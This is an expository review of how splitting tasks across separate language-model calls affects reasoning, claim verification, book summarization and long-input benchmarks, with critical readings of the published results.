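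The pattern suggests that the benefit depends on how obvious the split is. For SCAN and the last-letter task, people had already worked out a procedure that fits every problem, and the prompt included it. Arithmetic word problems have no such procedure. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the decompositions by hand, the model could solve almost all of the GSM8K problems it had previously failed. They did not find this surprising, since breaking a math problem into solvable parts essentially solves it. Their prompts also did not transfer well between domains. Examples of splitting arithmetic problems did not teach the model to split a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

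This result supports factored cognition's claim that working in small steps can get a model to answers it misses in one go. But the person who wrote the examples had already done the hard part, working out how to break the problems down, as in the toy tasks of Christiano and colleagues. Least-to-most prompting also barely restricts context, because every call in the second stage can see all the earlier answers.

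### Decomposed prompting

Least-to-most prompting fixes its list of subproblems at the start. *Reason from Future* (2025), which proposes reasoning backwards from the goal, criticizes this design because the model chooses the subproblems before it has any intermediate results, so they may turn out wrong or insufficient. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had already avoided a fixed list in *Decomposed Prompting* by letting the model choose each subquestion after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

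Their system has a main prompt, the decomposer, and a library of specialized prompts called handlers. The decomposer writes a subquestion and names the handler that should answer it. An ordinary program passes the subquestion to that handler, adds the answer to the decomposer's history and runs the decomposer again, until the decomposer signals that it has finished. Suppose the task is to take the fourth letter of each word in "Herbert Alexander Simon" and join them with spaces. One handler splits the name into three words. A second finds the fourth letter of each word, in three separate calls, and a third joins the results into "b x o".

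The handler that picks the letter is itself a small pipeline. Because the model used, text-davinci-002, had trouble finding a letter by its position, the handler first lists the letters with their positions and then looks up the right entry. The input to the lookup call doesn't include the rest of the name or the overall task. In this respect, decomposed prompting is much closer than least-to-most prompting to Ought's idea of workers who don't know the larger task.

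A handler can also call itself. To reverse a list, the system splits it in half, sends each half back to the same prompt, and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. Once a list is down to about three items, the model reverses it directly with chain of thought. Khot and colleagues tested this on lists of up to ten items with davinci-001, a weaker model. Ordinary chain of thought failed to generalize to lists longer than those in its examples, while the recursive version did much better.

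As a control, they also wrote out the entire decomposed procedure as a single chain of thought, so that the model would follow the same steps within one context. On list reversal, this version failed because the text became too long and convoluted. On the letter task, it did worse than the pipeline, whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as they added words. For these models, giving each step its own prompt therefore mattered as well as the procedure itself.

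But separate prompts also let each handler have its own worked examples. GPT-3 could take only about 2,049 tokens, so the researchers had to shrink CommaQA, a dataset of synthetic multi-step questions over long passages, to fit four examples into a chain-of-thought prompt. Each handler's prompt contained eight. The pipeline did better on CommaQA, but a model with a million-token window could fit all the examples in one prompt.

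Other gains came more from search or formatting than from reasoning in small steps. On three sets of questions that combine facts from several articles, the pipeline could search for documents at each subquestion, while the baseline searched once, with the original question. The pipeline scored higher in every main comparison except for a near tie on HotpotQA with the Codex model. Using a second call to extract the final answer from the model's reasoning raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on the simpler MultiArith. The baseline had looked for the words "answer is" and missed answers that the model phrased differently, so those gains don't show whether decomposition improves arithmetic.

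### Iterated decomposition at Ought

Reppert and colleagues at Ought applied decomposition to more realistic material. They wanted to answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit, a research assistant that Ought developed. In their method, iterated decomposition, a developer starts with a simple pipeline, runs it on papers with known answers, and inspects the record of every call to find the one that failed. The developer then improves that call or splits it further, and repeats the process.

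| Task | Starting pipeline | Final pipeline | Answers tested |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Did the clinical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups of participants were there? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well did participants adhere to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 38% | 69% | 100 |

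These are large gains on held-out papers, although some samples are small. The 25% and 65% for describing placebos are 5 and 13 correct answers out of 20. The starting point was already a pipeline, in which a small model ranked a paper's paragraphs and a GPT-3 model answered from the top one alone. Most of the table therefore compares a crude pipeline with a better one. The baseline closest to a single pass put the paper into the prompt, and it scored 69% on detecting placebos and 30% on describing them. But GPT-3 models of that period could take in only a few thousand tokens, and many papers are longer, so this baseline is a poor guide to how a current model would do with the full text.

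For placebos, the researchers ran two methods in parallel. The first imitated a careful reader: it found the groups in the trial, described each one, and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. The second put questions to the model about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the second method. The first contributed almost nothing, because whenever it tentatively identified a placebo group, it also found that participants might have known which group they were in, and so returned no answer. A keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on detection but only 10% on describing the placebo, so the model calls mattered for that harder task.

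On adherence, 80% of the starting pipeline's errors were claims that the paper did not mention something it did mention, and in every such case the ranking step had picked the wrong paragraph. Better paragraph selection raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and expert-written worked examples raised it to 70%. Accuracy fell back to 54% when the researchers added a call to prune the selected paragraphs, and also when they instead added one to fill in missing context. On QASPER, better selection added 17 points and worked examples added another 14. The right passages and a clear idea of what a good answer looks like seem to have helped these models more than finer reasoning steps did.

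### Models that reason without a special prompt

In 2022, researchers had to prompt models to reason step by step. Many models now write long reasoning without prompting before they answer, and this still counts as end-to-end reasoning even if they list and answer subquestions within it.

Advice to users has changed accordingly. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) reports advice to give reasoning models plain prompts, because telling them to think step by step may hinder them. It also quotes OpenAI's comparison of a reasoning model to a senior co-worker who needs only a goal. This is advice, not a test of decomposition, and it applies more to instructions within a call than to pipelines that give each step its own context.

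*Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested whether adding yes-or-no subquestions about the parts of a numerical claim helps models check it when they are also given extra computation. The extra computation was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning and a scoring method selects one. Unexpectedly, the subquestions lowered performance. Some concerned points that were not central to the claim, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The subquestions were also redundant, because the samples already covered different aspects of the claim.

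That result comes from one kind of task and does not show whether the 83-point gap on SCAN would persist. A more informative experiment would repeat Khot and colleagues' control on a current reasoning model, running the same procedure once in a single context and once in separate calls. If the gap closed, the early gains came largely from weaknesses that newer models have overcome. If it persisted, separate contexts would be useful in themselves, even on short problems.

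Some researchers also use decomposition to train reasoning models. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to write subquestions without solving them. These subquestions then guide a second model's reasoning. Like iterated amplification, this method can produce a better reasoner without requiring a permanent pipeline.

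### Factored verification

A pipeline can also split an existing answer. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, used this approach at Elicit to detect hallucinations in summaries. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the source text did not support it, even if the claim was true.

One call breaks the summary into claims. Separate calls then judge each claim against the source, and the program multiplies the resulting probabilities:

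P(summary correct) = P(claim 1 correct) × P(claim 2 correct) × … × P(claim n correct).

A summary with three claims at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 gets a score of 0.51. The program compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the summary contains a hallucination. (A low score must indicate a hallucination, although the inequality in the paper's text is reversed.) The formula treats errors in different claims as independent, an assumption George and Stuhlmüller made for simplicity. It also penalizes longer summaries, since twenty claims at 0.97 each multiply to 0.54 even though none looks doubtful.

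The method was tested on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that gives two summaries of each document, one faithful and one containing a subtle hallucination.

| Method | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Few-shot prompt | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Chain of thought | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| All claims listed and checked in one prompt | 63.3% | – |
| Factored verification | 71.2% | 76.2% |

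With ChatGPT, factored verification was ten points better than chain of thought. A single prompt that asked the model to write out and verify each claim gained only about two points over chain of thought, so most of the ten-point gain came from doing the checks in separate calls. However, those calls may have used more computation in total, and George and Stuhlmüller did not equalize it.

With GPT-4, the advantage over chain of thought shrank to 0.7 points, or about 28 of the 4,000 items. Each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so the real difference could easily be zero. The smaller advantage may mean that a stronger model can keep track of several claims at once and no longer needs separate calls, but the table can't establish this. It has only two models, and the researchers scored them differently. For GPT-4, they used the probability that the base model assigned to the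 word "Yes", whereas they counted ChatGPT's plain yes-or-no answers as 1 or 0. They did not run the single-prompt version on GPT-4, so the effect of separate calls on that model is unknown. If some of the benchmark's labels are wrong or debatable, both GPT-4 methods may also have been near the highest achievable score. The choice of baseline matters too, because factored verification would seem to help GPT-4 enormously when measured against the few-shot score of 30.9%, which George and Stuhlmüller attribute to a quirk of the prompt.

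They then applied the method to summaries written for 200 real search queries, each answering the query from the abstracts of eight papers. To save computation, they treated each sentence as a claim and checked it only against the abstracts it cited. When they checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand, they agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they multiplied all the reported counts by two-thirds. Each model then revised its summary using the critiques of its unsupported sentences.

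| Model | Estimated hallucinations per summary, before → after | Summaries with a reported hallucination, before → after |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 → 0.49 | 54% → 42% |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 → 0.46 | 63% → 40% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 → 0.95 | 83% → 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 → 1.24 | 87% → 82% |

GPT-4 gained the most by this measure, although separate calls had barely helped it on HaluEval. The two results are compatible because the table compares summaries with and without revision, not separate checks with one long check. George and Stuhlmüller also tried a single long check, asking GPT-4 to find false claims in its whole summary and then revise it. They report that hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary, but GPT-4's starting count elsewhere in the paper is 1.26 before adjustment and 0.84 after, so it is unclear how the two experiments compare. The drop after revision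 may also be partly an artefact, because the same kind of check produced the critiques and counted the remaining errors. A revision could therefore lower the count by passing the check without becoming more accurate.

### When splitting claims makes checking worse

Other work on fact-checking has found little or no benefit from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a specialized checking model of the same name, tested splitting claims into two to four atomic facts and accepting a claim only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and specialized checkers had mixed results. Since the extra calls multiplied time and cost by two to four, the paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

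*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) investigates why results differ so much between studies. It compares three published splitting methods (VeriScore, Wice and FactScore) with no splitting. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50%. The WICE dataset consists of single claims from Wikipedia, while FELM consists of longer responses by ChatGPT.

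| Data | Checker | No split | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| WICE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak checkers and tends to hurt strong ones. On WICE, two of the three methods helped AlignScore, the weaker checker, by about two points, while all three hurt MiniCheck. The FELM results fit this conclusion less well, since VeriScore raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy by two points but lowered its F1 score, another measure of accuracy. How finely a method split the text also mattered. FactScore, which produced the most pieces (nearly nine per response on FELM), hurt the stronger checkers most.

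Splitting a statement into parts can hurt a good checker more than a weak one, because each part adds another chance of error. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, and a true statement is split into four parts that must all pass. If the errors are independent and the error rate stays at 5%, the checker now rejects the statement 18.5% of the time. To keep the original 5% rate, it would need an error rate of about 1.3% on each part. Simpler claims are easier to judge, so a weak checker may improve that much, but a strong one has less room to improve. Hu and colleagues used a less strict rule, the harmonic mean of the scores, but it still gives low scores a lot of weight. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2 average 0.48, just under their cutoff of 0.5.

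The split can also change what the checker has to judge. Hu and colleagues looked at cases that the checker got right without splitting and wrong with it, and they identified four kinds of error:

- leaving out context, including causal or comparative relations between parts of the claim
- ambiguity, such as a pronoun that no longer refers to anything
- over-decomposition into redundant or trivial pieces
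- altering the original meaning

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the relation between them. In the rail project example, "The budget rose because the survey found water" becomes "the budget rose" and "the survey found water". Both claims may be true even if the budget rose for another reason. The workers in the tunnel example failed in a similar way because no single call received the connection.

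Some of this damage can be repaired. When a model reviewed each split for such errors and redid it, FactScore's balanced accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. VeriScore's rose from 67.3% to 68.3%, three points above the result with no splitting. On a set of political claims, the same repair added only about half a point.

Retrieval also complicates these comparisons. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, each piece of a claim triggered its own search, so splitting changed the evidence as well as the question. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) treats evidence as the deciding factor. On PHEMEPlus, one of its three datasets, splitting raised the F1 score by 0.0625 when each subclaim came with evidence matched to it. When the researchers instead gave every subclaim the evidence for the whole claim, the benefit nearly disappeared. On MMM-Fact,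 noisy subclaims without matching evidence lowered the score by 0.0672. The best case for splitting therefore depends on retrieving the right evidence for each part, which was also the main source of improvement in Ought's work on scientific papers.

Checking a claim as a whole also has risks. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes compound claims in which the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts a third. A model that judges such a claim as a whole may let the support outweigh the contradiction, which separate checks can expose. Whether the claim is then rejected depends on how the verdicts are combined. The paper describes its rule in one place as a majority vote and in another as rejecting the claim if any part is refuted. Only the second rule would catch this error, since in a majority vote the two supported parts would outvote the refuted one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for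 Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split claims, similarly includes in its error analysis compound statements that the system did not split and then accepted on partial evidence.

A fixed rule for how finely to split is therefore unlikely to suit every text. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) makes this point about claims that vary widely in how many facts they contain, and proposes adjusting the split dynamically. Poor splits may also be less of a problem in some newer systems. For *VetScore* (2026), a checker for long answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 text segments by hand. They found mostly minor problems with 11 of the splits, including five slight shifts in meaning, but no invented or missing claims. When they corrected the faulty splits and ran the checker again, its scores changed by only 0.006 on average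 across the 120 segments. They did not compare the checker with one that judges each segment whole, so even accurate splitting may be no better than leaving the segments whole.

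## Summarizing books in pieces or in one reading

Most of the experiments on short problems would have fit into one prompt, but a novel was too long. GPT-3's window held only a few pages, so in 2021 anyone who wanted to summarize a whole book had to split the input. Later models can process most novels in a single pass, which lets researchers try both designs on the same books.

### OpenAI's tree of summaries

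Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used novels to test an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of training models on tasks whose results people can't easily judge. Reading a novel in order to rate one summary of it takes many hours. The researchers estimated that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example as their method, which they describe as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition.

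An ordinary program cuts the book into chunks, and the model summarizes each one at a fifth to a tenth of its length. The program then joins the summaries of neighbouring chunks, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the same model summarizes the combined text. This repeats until one summary is left. Because a passage from late in a book makes little sense alone, each call also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit.

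Labelers gave feedback on single nodes of this tree. At some nodes they wrote a summary for the model to imitate. At others they compared two of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons for reinforcement learning. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received at that node, so they didn't need to know the book. At the higher nodes, that text consisted of other summaries, so a labeler could approve a combined summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from a lower node. But the tree makes such a mistake easier to find, since a person can trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage.

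For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. Labelers also gave these scores to some human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

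As a test of oversight, this was a partial success. Feedback from people who hadn't read the books produced a model whose summaries occasionally matched the quality of those written by people who had. But ratings of whole-book summaries were clearly lower than ratings at any individual node, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from level to level. This is a problem for factored cognition, which relies on steps that look good separately producing a good result together. Further training didn't fix it, as a model trained on the whole tree did no better than one trained only on the first merge and the chunks below it.

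Wu and colleagues also concede the summaries "lack coherence" and often read like lists of events. They suspected that decomposition might be part of the problem. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. They also worried that the summaries would miss themes that build through small moments, such as a growing resentment, because each moment is too minor for a chapter summary.

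### How a clue disappears

A pipeline splits a hypothetical 120,000-token mystery novel into 60 chunks of 2,000 tokens each. In the fourth chunk, two heirs quarrel over a will while the housekeeper winds the hall clock with her left hand. The worker has 200 tokens to summarize the chunk. Its summary includes the quarrel but omits which hand she used, which is reasonable given the text the worker has received.

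In the last chapter, the inspector explains that the murderer was left-handed, glances at the clock and makes an arrest, but the novel ends without naming the culprit. The last worker summarizes this correctly. Six calls then merge ten summaries each, and a final call merges the six results. These results include the fact that the murderer was left-handed, but not which character is left-handed. The final summary must therefore either omit the culprit or rely on a guess, and the quarrelling heirs would be a plausible one.

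The clue was lost at the first level, when 120,000 tokens were summarized in 12,000. Improving the later calls can't bring it back, because none of them receives the original text. Xu and colleagues count this loss from cross-chunk dependence under task fidelity. Giving earlier summaries to later workers doesn't help either, because those summaries already omit the detail about the hand. A system could recover the clue by searching the original text for left-handed characters after the last chapter, but the OpenAI tree only passes summaries upwards. A single pass has both passages in its context, although it may still miss the connection.

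Consistent with this, a separate model in one of Wu and colleagues' side experiments answered questions about books and films better from the summaries one level below the top than from the final summary. Those lower summaries are longer, so some loss of detail in the final one was to be expected.

### Merging many summaries or updating one

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of summarizing a book by prompting a model without further training. Hierarchical merging is a simplified version of the OpenAI tree. In incremental updating, the model keeps one running summary, revises it after each chunk and compresses it when it gets too long. Each call therefore includes some information about the story so far, which should help the model connect events across chunks, but it wouldn't recover a detail that the first update had left out.

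The researchers bought 100 recent books with an average length of 190,000 tokens, far more than GPT-4's context window of 8,000. Four annotators read GPT-4's summaries, but not the books, and marked whatever confused them. They found 840 problems in the incremental summaries and 353 in the hierarchical ones. Most were omissions, such as a "mysterious man" with no explanation of who he is.

To test more models, Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the summaries. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds none of eight kinds of confusion. Annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 78% of the problems it flagged, about the same as the 80% for problems flagged by people. Nobody measured how many problems GPT-4 missed.

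| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

Larger chunks helped Claude 2 a lot with incremental updating but didn't help with merging. A book of average length takes 93 rounds of updating with the small chunks and only three with the large ones, so the incremental summaries were probably incoherent because they were rewritten so many times. With large chunks, Claude 2 read each book in nearly one pass, but its summaries were no more coherent than those it merged from dozens of fragments.

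Readers also cared about more than coherence. When the annotators compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, they preferred the incremental summaries for detail, 83% to 11%, and the hierarchical ones for structure, 59% to 35%. They also preferred the hierarchical summaries overall, 54% to 44%, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A coherent summary can also leave out a third of the plot. *A History of Burning*, one of the 100 books, follows several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. When given the book in large chunks, Claude 2 omitted the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the ending. Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 could have noticed this from the summary alone. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating summaries of particular aspects of a book, still applies both procedures to books that exceed a model's window.

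### Summaries judged by people who knew the books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) recruited 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024. Five models summarized the novels, GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim against the book. All five models used hierarchical merging, but with very different chunk sizes. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so the two models with the largest chunks often received a whole novel at once.

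| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful claims | Summaries with omissions | Summaries with errors in chronology |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |

Claude 3 Opus's results seem to be good evidence for reading the whole book, but GPT-4 Turbo's are not. GPT-4 Turbo's chunks were almost 50 times as long as GPT-4's, but its claims were no more faithful and readers complained of omissions more often. Both large-chunk models made fewer chronological errors, as one would expect if cutting up a story obscures the order of events. But the table includes no model run with both small and large chunks, so the effect of chunk size can't be separated from that of the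 model.

Summaries from whole-book reading also had a typical fault, which was to overemphasize the ending at the expense of the beginning. This affected 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's. Claude 2 had done the same with *A History of Burning*. A clue in the fourth chunk may therefore also be lost in a single pass, although for a different reason.

### Claims about whole novels

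In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) tested whole-book reading more directly. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them. The two claims in each pair differ in one point, which makes one true and the other false. The website for the benchmark, called NoCha, gives an example from a fantasy novel. One claim is that a character can work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens, and the other is that she can't. The second is true, because the key turns out to be a cure for poisoning and opens nothing.

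The model receives the entire novel and one claim at a time, and it gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4%, while every open-weight model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On a sample of pairs, the commercial models averaged 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough to judge the claims and 41.6% when the claims required reasoning over the whole book. Human readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels on single claims, about 20 points above GPT-4o's single-claim accuracy of about 77%.

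Two experiments by Karpinska and colleagues are relevant to splitting books, though they didn't test a pipeline of workers. In the first, they asked about individual stories in four collections. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower when given a whole collection of about 129,000 tokens than when given only the relevant story. Sending each question to the right story would avoid this severe context rot. The Gemini models were hardly affected.

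In the second experiment, a keyword search picked 50 excerpts, together averaging 17% of a book, and GPT-4o judged the claims using only these. It scored 51.0%, compared with 58.2% when given the full text, on nearly the same pairs. With the excerpts, it correctly answered 73.3% of the pairs that depended on a sentence or two but only 41.4% of those that depended on the whole book. Cutting the input helped when it was clear in advance which part mattered, but this is not clear for many claims about a novel.

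These scores are from mid-2024 models, so they are evidence of how hard the task was but not of how well a 2026 model would do.

### The same books read both ways

Ou and Lapata (2025) make a closer comparison in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with a 128,000-token context window, to summarize 194 literary works published after 2022. In one condition the model summarized each book in a single pass, and in another it summarized 8,000-token chunks and then merged the summaries.

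AlignScore, one of their measures, estimates how well a summary agrees with the source text. Another, PRISMA, splits the model's summary and an expert's plot summary into individual facts and measures how closely the two sets match, so a model scores higher for covering what the expert considered important. The table gives results for the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

| Method | Agreement with the book (AlignScore) | Match with expert summary (PRISMA) |
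| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Single pass | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Hierarchical merging | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging, with key sentences from the book added | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Merging, with cited passages instead of summaries | 78.4 | 21.8 |

With the larger model, merging covered the plot better than the single pass and was just as faithful. With the 8-billion-parameter version, merging also covered more (37.8 against 33.2), but the single-pass summaries were more faithful (60.7 against 55.8). The larger model's results on long court records were much the same as on novels.

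However, the two methods didn't always receive the same text. The books averaged 133,000 tokens, and Ou and Lapata cut off whatever exceeded the model's context window before the single pass. For many novels, the single-pass input therefore lacked the ending, which a plot summary needs. The average book exceeded the window only slightly, so the truncation may not explain the whole seven-point gap, but it makes the result weak evidence against single-pass reading.

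Their best method tries to prevent lost clues by giving the model sentences from the original along with the summaries at each merge, so that it can check the summaries against the book. The clue about the left-handed housekeeper would survive only if the extraction step chose her sentence, and that step works on one chunk at a time, just as the worker did. When passages from the book replaced the summaries, agreement with the text rose sharply, but the match with the expert summary collapsed. The model had filled its summaries with casual dialogue and scene descriptions that were accurate but irrelevant.

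Truncation need no longer be a problem. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) puts *The Count of Monte Cristo*, a book of about half a million words, at close to 600,000 tokens, which fits in the million-token windows of current models. Repeating Ou and Lapata's experiment with such a model would give both designs the full text.

### Judging a summary of a long book

Studies of book summaries struggle to find judges who have read the book. Kim and colleagues paid $200 per novel for about 11 hours of work, even though their annotators had already read the books for pleasure. Ou and Lapata checked claims by hand for only one novel, which is too few to rank the methods. They found 60.0% of the claims correct after a single pass, 59.1% after ordinary merging, and 72.7% when they added key sentences. Readers are fairly dependable on specific points of plot (a second group agreed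 with 148 of 152 NoCha labels), but they have more room to differ on what a summary should have included.

Readers would be easier to find for famous books, but those books are also in models' training data. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete several reference summaries in BookSum, an older collection of classics, from their opening words. Changing the names does not reliably fix this. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from well-known novels with altered characters, it recognized the books and identified the changes. Memorization could hide a pipeline's weakness, since a worker model that sees one chapter of a famous mystery may be able to name the culprit from its training data. Recent books avoid this problem only for a while, because a 2023 novel that was new to the models in FABLES may be in the training data of a model from 2026.

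Two studies from 2026 examine the role of memory by having models summarize novels with and without the text. In *Attention Flows*, nine models summarized 150 novels both ways. Their summaries shared very little wording with Wikipedia's, which is evidence against copying, but the models may still have remembered the plots. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* withholds the title and author when it supplies the text, and tells the model not to use prior knowledge. A model may still recognize *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The study also uses the same two models to write and judge the summaries, so a preference for their own style could affect the verdicts.

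Kim and colleagues measured a further weakness of model judges. They gave models one claim at a time, as in factored verification, and asked whether the book supported it. The table shows the F1 score for detecting unfaithful claims, which is high only if a judge catches most of them and raises few false alarms.

| Judge | Evidence supplied | F1 on unfaithful claims |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |
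| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by human readers | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Entire book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Entire book | 0.58 |

Splitting the evidence less therefore helped, but even the best judge was too unreliable to replace readers. Half of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, which a short quotation rarely supports. The test contained only 69 unfaithful claims, and all the judges were models from early 2024. *LongNovel* (2026) turns this kind of detection into a benchmark. It uses runs of consecutive chapters, 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long, so that a judge has to compare chapters to find an error.

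An automatic judge can also miss the same details as the pipeline it evaluates. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) scores summaries against key facts drawn from chunks of about 4,000 tokens. If the housekeeper's left hand didn't look important in its chunk, it may be missing from the key facts too, in which case a summary that left it out would lose no points.

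## Long-input tests: one pass, chunks and recursive calls

Book summaries are hard to grade because few judges have read the book. Most long-input benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions with definite answers. Researchers can then change the length of the input or the size of the chunks and measure the effect on accuracy. But many of the tasks are artificial, such as finding a number in a list, so the results may not apply to novels or rail reports.

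### How well models use what they accept

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks that stayed equally difficult as the input grew. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has an interest in this result, but it has published its code.

In most of the tests, the researchers hid one sentence in a long text about something else and asked a question that only this sentence answered. Models do very well on the usual version of this test, in which the question and the sentence share most of their words. When the sentence resembled the question less, accuracy fell faster as the text grew, although the better models could answer the same questions when the text was short. The position of the sentence did not notably affect accuracy.

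The researchers also added distractors, sentences that almost answer the question. If the question was about writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, whereas GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. Real documents about a single project are full of distractors. The rail report might give one steel price for the chosen route, others for two rejected routes, and another from last year's estimate.

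Sentence order matters as well as length. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which destroyed its logical order. The researchers had expected the opposite and have no definite explanation.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did much better with the short version. Letting the models think first raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't contain two dates that were there.

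This gap is roughly the most that a pipeline could gain by splitting such an input. The short version was built from dataset labels that already identified the right passages. A pipeline has to find them itself, and a worker may overlook one or pass along a distractor.

### One fact or every line

To answer "What price does the report assume for steel?", a model has to find one fact, and a longer report only adds text to ignore. To answer "Do more of the budget items assume dry ground than wet?", it has to read and judge every budget item, so the work grows with the number of items. A model can be excellent at the first kind of question and poor at the second.

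In Xu and colleagues' study of chunking, GPT-4o working in a single pass always found the value that belonged to a given key, at every length up to 128,000 tokens. When it had to find a number by rank, such as the third-smallest in a list, its accuracy fell from 67% at 1,000 tokens to 33% at 128,000. Retrieval could also fail abruptly. Llama 3.1 70B looked up keys perfectly up to 32,000 tokens and scored 91% at 64,000, but only 15% at 128,000, the full length of its window.

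*Oolong* (2025) introduced a benchmark for the second kind of question. In its synthetic part, the input is a list of general-knowledge questions, one per line, each with a date and a user number. One list has 3,182 questions. Each question belongs to one of six categories, such as "location" or "numeric value", but the input doesn't say which. The model might have to determine whether "numeric value" is more common in the list than "abbreviation". A keyword search won't answer this because the category depends on what each question means. The other part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a series in which people play Dungeons & Dragons (*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, 2026). Its questions also involve counting and combining events across episodes.

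The frontier models of 2025 did poorly on OOLONG. Even strong models had trouble regulating how much they reasoned about such dense input, and some reached their limit of thinking tokens. *Oolong* suggests that a model might do better if it double-checked less often, even if a few errors got through.

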